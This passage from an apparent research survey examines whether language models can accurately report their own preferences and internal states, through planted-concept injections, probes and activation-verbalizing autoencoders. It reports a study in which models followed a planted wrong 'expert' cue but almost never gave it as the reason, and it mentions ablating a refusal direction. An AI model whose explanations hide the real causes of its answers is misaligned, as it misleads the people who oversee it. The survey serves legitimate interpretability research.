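The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character and never showed them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was applying, and these estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the same models' reports correlated at only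 0.10 and −0.01.

This rules out three of the five sources. The weights were random, so they couldn't have come from books. No published study described these models' weights, and the models couldn't look back at their own choices because they gave their reports in separate conversations. That leaves a stored fact or access to the weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know which it was, and say that training on the choices may have created a disposition to report the weights without introspection.

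The accuracy is moderate, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation. Training the models on the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters, whose choices the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

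This design leaves unclear whose preferences the models describe. A reader of a novel can infer from a character's choices that the character likes high ceilings, but this isn't self-knowledge. The models may likewise have learned facts about Macbeth and reported those, although they also use the same facts to make choices.

### Looking for a shared cause

To tell whether a model is recalling a stored fact or accessing what drives its choices, researchers have to compare what happens inside it when it chooses and when it reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* does this by repeating the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the random preferences, and only late in training. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preference weights at 0.82,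 but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had trained it only on choices.

So a model can learn to choose by a set of preferences well before it can report them. This is evidence against the simplest version of the stored-fact explanation, in which a model that learns the choices automatically learns the description too. The description may still be stored, but take longer to learn.

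The researchers then took the early and late versions of the model and added small sets of extra weights, called adapters, each trained on the choices of one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both members chose well but only the one on the late version reported well. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

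The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. An experiment on a smaller model, with 40 layers, supports this. The model's reports were poor when all its layers were trained on the choices, but much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the preferences into the early part of the model. This is probably the strongest evidence of grounding in any of these studies, because moving the preference changed the report.

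Because the two groups' similarity scores overlap, the score is better at telling the groups apart than at classifying an individual model. The researchers also acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons. Some of what choosing and reporting share may have little to do with the preference itself, because even randomly chosen parts of an adapter carried over between the two tasks better in the accurate models than in the others.

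*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that this kind of evidence can badly mislead. With each multiple-choice question, Eftekharizadeh told the models that an expert had picked a certain option, which was always wrong. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of four models gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

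A model might still use the expert's opinion when it composes the explanation, without mentioning it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a set of directions in the activations that identified which option the expert had named, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Changing the activations along these directions shifted the model's word probabilities at a chosen point in the explanation more than similar random changes did. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted the directions again, the new, meaningless directions still produced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the shift therefore had nothing to do with what the expert had said, so it doesn't prove that the explanation draws on the real cause of the answer.

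Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established", because the explanation could draw on the cue by a route nobody tested. The same control would be useful for musical keys. If researchers rotate a model's circle of keys and the model's self-description changes, they should also rotate a "circle" fitted to shuffled key names. If the description changes just as much, the change is due to the disturbance and not to the order of the keys.

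### Does a model know itself better than an outsider would?

Another approach compares a model with an outsider who has the same information. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, which suggests privileged access. But a model can do this by simulating its own response. Asked whether the next chord it writes would be major, it could work out the chord, check whether it is major, and answer. It would predict better than any outsider, but its answer would contain no information about how it chose the chord.

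Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar, and got a negative result. A model's knowledge of grammar is reflected in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and researchers can also ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. If models had privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of other models. They did match somewhat better, but according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, similarity between models explained most of the difference.

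Similarity also matters in the most ambitious of these studies. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, such as "city names". They inserted the feature's pattern into the explaining model as though it were a word, and used descriptions from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. They ran two tests, each scored out of 100. For features the explainers hadn't seen, a second model graded the descriptions. For whole activations, the score reflects how well a description predicts what the activation responds to.

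| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The last two columns support a weaker conclusion than Li and colleagues' claim that models have privileged access to their own internals. Llama-3.1-8B explains itself much better than Qwen explains it, but Llama's earlier version explains it equally well. People don't usually call an ability self-knowledge when a closely related model has it to the same degree. Similar activations seem to be what helps, and the researchers' own analysis also found that similarity predicts success.

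Li and colleagues' other two tasks concern causes. In one, the explainer predicts how the target model's answer would change if part of its activations came from a different sentence, for example if "Paris is the capital of" received activations from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen. In the other, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts whether and how the hint affects the answer. Qwen scored 83.4% on this task and Llama 58.1%. These gaps are large, but the study tested no close relative of Qwen, so similarity between explainer and target could explain them too.

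Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks. It predicted that the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, when the researchers had arranged for this to happen in about half. Models hardly use whatever access they have to such facts until someone trains them to. The training also changes the explainer while the target stays fixed, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

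### Labels that can be read off the input

Researchers have also tried to test whether a model has access to its own activations by deriving labels from them and asking the model to predict those labels. For example, suppose a model represents musical keys on the circle of fifths, with C at the top, and researchers label each key "right" or "left" according to which half of the circle its activation falls in. They show the model some labelled keys and ask it to label new ones. The model could succeed without access to its activations, just as a music student could, because the keys on the right are usually written with sharps and those on the left with flats.

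Singh and colleagues found this problem in two published studies. In the first, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations as it read short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. After seeing labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance. Some of the labels came from a probe for wrongdoing, so the model could have predicted those by judging the behaviour.

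To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before they trained the probe. The probe still found a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer had anything to do with right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Other labels in the study came from the directions in which the activations varied most. For these, simple classifiers given only the words' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better.

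In the second study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model held on to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. They sorted the strengths into three groups and had the model predict the group, then did the same for the strength of the contradicting claim. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the fact and 54% for the claim. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%. For Gemma 3 27B, the model scored 48% and 42%, and the classifiers 57% and 50%.

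These results show that a model could have passed both tests without looking inside itself, but not that it did. The test with shuffled labels is also hard to interpret, because even a model with some access may be unable to find an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a limited number of examples. Singh and colleagues have shown that success on such tests isn't evidence of access until someone has checked what an outsider can do with the input.

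For the keys, researchers would need labels that differ from the textbook. For instance, if a model's circle is slightly distorted, so that A♭ major lies too close to C major, they could ask the model which keys are closer together than the circle of fifths predicts.

### Reports that follow the wrong signal

A report can also depend on the model's activations and still be about the wrong thing. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights in 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They trained a probe for each state. The probes seem to measure something real, since pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction made its replies sound happier, or more interested, and so on.

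The same push changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. So the ratings depend on these activations, which would satisfy a definition that requires only a causal link. But each rating should follow its own state most closely, and it did so in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating was far more strongly associated with the probe for interest (0.77) than with the probe for happiness (0.10). A finer statistical test found that ratings followed their own state slightly more closely than other states.

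Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking the question changed the state. The probe reading shifted by about three standard deviations after the question, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. When the rating clearly followed its own probe, readings taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken afterwards. A model might therefore report its present state with some accuracy but reveal very little about its state before the question, which is what the questioner wanted to know.

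Asking a model about the circle of keys can't change the circle in its weights, but it can change the activations that express it. For example, the map of the night sky discussed earlier disappeared from the models' main directions when sentences were about a star's age instead of its neighbours. To find out whether a model's description draws on the circle it uses for writing music, researchers should measure the circle both when the model is composing and when it is asked about the keys. They should also check that disturbing something similar, such as the circle of months, doesn't change the description of the keys.

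### A trained copy that puts activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method whose descriptions depend on a model's activations by design. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, reads ordinary text and stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation from the target in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the second and third copies together to make this error as small as possible:

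$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $\text{AR}(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of it. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The verbalizer's texts can reveal things that later affect the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

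Whether this is self-description depends on which copy counts as the self. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the core idea as "to train Claude to explain its own activations". But the verbalizer, the copy that writes the text, has different weights from the target and never read the target's input. Nobody asks the target anything, and its own descriptions of itself would stay the same. The verbalizer doesn't even have to be a copy of the exact model it reads. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of its original model, much as Llama-3-8B could explain Llama-3.1-8B. A natural language autoencoder is closer to a probe that writes sentences. Premise 4 concerns what the model itself says, so these texts can't satisfy it.

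A verbalizer's descriptions of a model's activations may show how much the model's own answers leave out. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately when given a verbalizer's descriptions of 4 to 8 activations than when given the text itself. The activations apparently contained clues that the model didn't use when it answered directly.

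The weakness of these texts is that they can be inaccurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards a text for picking out the right activation, whether or not it says anything true about what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, a text says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first claim alone, so the score might hardly change if the second claim were instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that the training does not require a text to rule out competing accounts of the same activation.

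Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly support this. They deleted single claims from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but false claims that were close to the topic helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training. All of these claims were about what the target had been reading, which is easy to check. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the target was doing.

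So the verbalizer has the opposite fault to a model that recites a textbook: its text depends on the activation but may be false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method can't currently reveal the geometry of representations. The circle of keys is a geometric relation among twelve activations, and the method reads one at a time. Researchers could run it on the name of each key and note which other keys the texts mention. If the text for C major mentioned G and F, that might reflect where C lies in the target model. But the verbalizer is a full language model that has learned music theory from the same books, so it could recognise C in the activation and supply the neighbours from memory.

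## Reports of states planted by experimenters

Injection is the most direct test of premise 4, that the structure or state causes the description. The experimenter chooses which concept's pattern to add, and so knows what is there. The experimenter then asks the same question with and without the injection. If the model's answers differ, the injected pattern caused the difference.

An answer can still depend on the injected pattern for uninteresting reasons. If experimenters push a model towards saying "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because of that push.

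### Lindsey's procedure

Lindsey, who first published these experiments in October 2025, used 50 randomly chosen words, including "trumpets". The procedure for one word has four steps.

1. Ask the model "Tell me about trumpets" and record its activation at one layer, just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for the same request with other words. The remainder, $v$, is the pattern for trumpets.
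2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question to the end of the reply, replace each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
4. Repeat the conversation without the injection.

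Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes and named the right concept. The claim of detection also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the tested model couldn't infer the injection from its own words. The yes-or-no question matters too, because the injected pattern for trumpets makes the word "trumpets" more likely, but there is no obvious reason why it should make "yes" more likely.

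Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

The model usually failed to notice a weak injection. A very strong one made it lose track of the question, and an injection of "dust" led it to describe a speck of dust as though it could see one. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection even though the concept affected its reply, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

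Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. An injection might make a model say yes to everything, but the same patterns didn't increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Or the model might claim a detection as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Random patterns had to be several times stronger than concept patterns before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

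The model seems to need the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's account of its own intentions. The experimenter inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply, where it didn't fit the conversation, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 answered that it was an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that reply, the model answered that it had meant to say it. The second answer is false, but we would expect it from a model that uses its earlier activations to determine what it was about to say.

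### The circuit behind detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They worked mainly with the open model Gemma3-27B, which detected about 39% of injections with no false positives.

They found that detection depends on features they call gates, which make the model more likely to answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to a particular kind of disturbance. One that responds to geological terms, for instance, becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, and if the gates become weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

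To test this account, the researchers held the 200 strongest gates at their normal levels during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their injection levels in runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The report therefore depends on an internal state, but more directly on the gates' levels than on the injected concept.

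Naming the concept mostly uses parts of the model other than the gates. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", holding the gates at their normal levels reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Nobody trained these models to detect injections. The base version of Gemma, which has only learned to predict text, reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, the ability to tell the difference appeared with preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, but not with training to imitate good answers. The subject of the preference data hardly affected the result, and Macar and colleagues don't know why this training has the effect.

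Training also seems to make models report planted states less often. Assistants learn to refuse some requests, and perhaps also to deny having thoughts. The researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. At a weaker injection strength, the detection rate then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the planted state rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

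Another experiment added a single pattern, trained to encourage accurate reports, to every run. The pattern raised detection of concepts it hadn't been trained on by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms. Since it was the same in every trial, it contained no information about whether a concept had been injected, so that information must already have been available inside the model.

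### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it. To answer correctly, the model had to use what it had stored from that exchange. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting replies. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference too small to notice in conversation.

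The experimenters then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a model of this kind could use its own earlier activations, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, but without an injection it rose only to 0.8%. If the document had simply made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of injection, both figures should have risen substantially.

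The researchers also used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, which reads an activation from the middle of the model as though the model had to answer from it. The signs of an injection were strongest around layer 60 of 64 and faded sharply in the last few layers. This would fit the gates in Gemma, though the researchers haven't tested whether Qwen has the same features.

The information in the document may not have been what helped. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted answers to some unrelated questions. They hardly affected answers about plain facts, such as whether people can breathe underwater, but they shifted answers to questions that confuse the model, such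 as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can report interventions, but say they haven't shown that it monitors its own states in any stronger sense.

### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither raised a false alarm in a few dozen control trials, but neither named the injected concept correctly more than 14% of the time at any layer.

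The models' wrong guesses showed no sign of partial access to the content of the injected thought. A model with partial access should sometimes mistake trumpets for trombones. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

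Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the right word comes later because the injection keeps pushing them towards it. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones as late as 43 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected injections almost as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. A commenter on *Introspection or entropy*, a forum post that re-examines these experiments, also objects to leaving an injection on while the model answers, because it keeps making the concept's own words more likely.

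Some information about the concept survived after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched off the injection. They gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. Under the best prompt, Qwen picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection had lasting effects, not that the model recognised them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree.

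Even yes answers need some caution, because Qwen3-235B also agreed to false claims under a strong injection. It said 29% of the time that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald think that it does detect injections at the layers where they ran these checks. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself.

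### Unusual states that come from the prompt

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected something, so a model that detects only unusualness will score as well as one that detects injections. Singh and colleagues separated unusualness from injection with a condition they call "gaslight", in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This can make the model's state unusual without anyone editing its activations.

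Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on the original test, but they also tended to report an injected thought in the gaslight trials. That result alone isn't very damaging, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened, and a person in the same position might well choose the injection. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still mostly chose the injection, and its accuracy was close to chance. In all three conditions, Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely passed the test with two answers but also failed the one with three.

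Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access, not an alternative to it, if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. They showed three small models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked which. On average, the models picked the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

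Two controls by Zou and colleagues make it less likely that the models did that task through a general sense of oddness. The models did not reliably pick a position in the list when the concept's own word was placed there without an injection, or when a random pattern of the same size was injected there. However, Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, and their out-of-place word is a milder disturbance than an order to be obsessed with something.

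The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "introspection". On either meaning, the reports depend on the model's internal state. But a report can depend on a state without describing it in any detail, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without indicating which room is on fire or what is burning. A model's description of how it arranges musical keys has to be judged by its content.

### Changes that models failed to report

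*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the clearest negative result, from tests on eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. Ferrara set parts of the models' activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise to them or replaced them, and asked the models whether anything had changed.

Ferrara measured success with a quantity called AUROC. Take one trial with a real intervention and one without, and compare how strongly the model claims a change in each. AUROC is the chance that the claim is stronger in the real one, with ties counting half:

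$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{real}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{real}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

where $g$ is the strength of the claim. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that always says yes also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. When the answers are only yes or no, this simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

where $H$ is the share of yeses after a real intervention and $F$ the share without one. This puts the results above on a single scale, treating the probabilities from *Latent Introspection* as shares of yeses.

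| Source | Model and condition | Yes after injection | Yes without | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the right name | 0% | at least 0.60 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | about 39% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, base version | about 40% | 42.3% | 0.49 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
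| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0% | 0.77 |

The base version of Gemma says yes about as often as the finished one, but its yeses are worthless.

None of Ferrara's eight models did better than chance at reporting whether there had been an intervention. In 11,216 pairs of trials with two of them, AUROC was about 0.5007. For yes-or-no answers, that would mean a difference of about 0.14 percentage points between how often the models said "yes" with and without an intervention. Yet the activations of both models contained the information, since a probe detected interventions from them with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. After extra training on this task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged all 200 new trials correctly, so small models can learn to make such reports.

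Without the extra training, that Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time. But when Ferrara asked how confident it was, its confidence was lower after an intervention, and confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Most of Ferrara's interventions damage or scramble an activation instead of adding a concept to it, and even Claude Opus 4.1 rarely detected random patterns. Model size alone doesn't explain the failure, since Zou and colleagues got positive results with concepts in models of 4 to 12 billion weights.

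Some successes are also less impressive than they look. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues found that injections can make a Llama model with 8 billion weights more inclined to say yes in general. They therefore altered one of several sentences and asked the model which one, because a bias towards yes wouldn't help it answer correctly.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used this task with nine sentences to find out how hard it is. They compared OLMo's answers with those of a probe that read its activations.

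| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A strong disturbance at one sentence evidently leaves a trace at later tokens because of how the network passes information along. OLMo still had to learn to use the trace, but by then it was very easy to read. A model could answer correctly by using this one signal, without wider access to its own workings. OLMo's success also depended heavily on the setting, and fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

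### Would the leading models do better?

Almost all of the experiments that challenge Lindsey's findings use open models because outsiders can't inject states into Claude, as Singh and colleagues say of their own work. So a defender of Lindsey can reply that the gaslight test shows what Llama can't do, and that Claude may be different.

This reply has some support, since Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments and also performed best. But among the other Claude models, Lindsey found no strong link between capability and success, and versions of the same model with different final training behaved very differently. Singh and colleagues also point out that Llama-3.1-70B detects injections considerably more often than Claude did. If detection rates measured introspection, this older open model would be the better introspector. But it failed to tell an injection from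 an instruction, which suggests that the detection rate is a poor measure of introspection, for Claude as well.

Results from open models are also inconsistent. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with the same model on which Lederman and Mahowald succeeded. Singh and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found only a weak effect in that model when they asked a bare question, with 55% accuracy, but accuracy rose to between 79% and 94% when they added any document to the prompt. Both failures and successes may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model.

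In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models. The models most likely to have this ability belong to the leading companies, so Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with access to those models to show that the models are different. That seems right. Singh and colleagues' test with three answers requires only a new prompt and an injection, so a company could run it on its current models without much trouble.

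### From a planted thought to a lasting structure

If the leading models passed all of these tests and could reliably report whether someone had injected "trumpets" or only mentioned trumpets in the prompt, this would show that a model can report a momentary state. It would still be weak evidence that a model can describe its internal structure, such as its circle of keys.

The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found responds to departures from a model's normal state. If a model has a circle of keys, that circle is part of its normal state, so the mechanism would have nothing to detect. An injected concept is also a single pattern, so success in reporting it would not by itself show that a model can report a relation among twelve patterns. The same limit applies to success in the J-space experiments.

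Models may be unable to tell a temporary change in their activations from a lasting change to their weights. In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen falsely that they had retrained its weights to favour some concept, when they had only injected the concept into its activations. Given the explanatory document, Qwen often agreed that it could detect the retraining, and its answers distinguished injected from ordinary trials with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% when the researchers described the change correctly.

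An experiment on the circle of keys would have to change the arrangement itself and keep that change in place whenever the keys come up. Researchers could start with two of the twelve keys, A major and E♭ major, which lie opposite each other on the circle of fifths. A lies between D and E, and E♭ lies between A♭ and B♭. The researchers would find the directions in the activations that represent the circle and swap the positions of A and E♭ in those directions only. They would have to edit the weights directly or make the same change on every input, rather than retrain the model.

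The researchers would first check that the model uses the altered circle. When asked to continue a piece from D major into a closely related key, it should now choose E♭ more often and A less often. Then, in a new conversation with no music in it, they would ask which keys lie next to D in the model's own arrangement. A model reciting a textbook would answer G and A, but an answer that depends on the altered structure should be G and E♭. A reply that something feels odd about E♭ would not count, since noticing a disturbance is a different ability. The researchers would also need a control, such as a swap of the same size in unrelated directions.

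Even the answer "G and E♭" would be ambiguous, because the exchange might have changed what the model believes about music. The model could then be giving a wrong answer to an ordinary question about keys and presenting it as a fact about itself. To check this, the researchers would need to ask separately which major keys are a fifth away from D. The most convincing result would be a model that still answers G and A to that question, but says that it places E♭ where A ought to be. The model could hardly have reached that second answer by thinking about music, and no textbook contains it.

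## Understanding: whether describing a structure is needed or enough

Suppose a model passed the test with the swapped keys. It would use a circle of fifths when it writes music, and that circle would cause what it says about itself. According to Premise 5, such a model understands how the keys are related. Whether it does depends on what understanding is, and philosophers developed most of their accounts of understanding for people, who can usually explain what they can do. A language model may be able to do something without being able to explain it, or the reverse, so it matters which ability an account requires.

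### Four accounts of understanding

An example from music theory makes the accounts easier to compare. C major and G major are closely related keys, mainly because they share six of their seven notes.

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding as a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. Someone who understands why C major and G major are closely related can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the shared notes to the close relation and back, and do the same for a similar pair, such as D major and A major. A pupil who has only memorised the sentence "they share six notes" knows the reason but lacks these abilities.

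Other philosophers define understanding as a grasp of what depends on what. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward writes about causes, and the relations between musical keys are closer to arithmetic, but we can ask similar questions about keys. Raising the F in C major by a semitone gives the notes of G major, and lowering the B by a semitone instead gives the notes of F major. A person who understands keys can work this out without having read it anywhere.

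Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the broader idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They find this idea in Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections" and in the work of Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes the connections as explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. For example, understanding how C major and G major are related means connecting their closeness to the single sharp in G major's key signature and to the G major chord that often leads back to C at the end of a piece.

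Finally, some philosophers equate understanding with compression. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes roughly that people understand something better the more useful information they can generate from a shorter accurate representation of it. There are 66 pairs of major keys, and someone could memorise how many notes each pair shares. The circle of fifths replaces all 66 facts with one rule:

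$$\text{shared notes} = \max(7 - d,\ 2)$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between the two keys by the shorter way round the circle. Beckmann and Queloz call a model's grasp of such a rule "principled understanding". They rank it above knowing separate facts about keys, which they in turn rank above merely recognising the same key under different descriptions.

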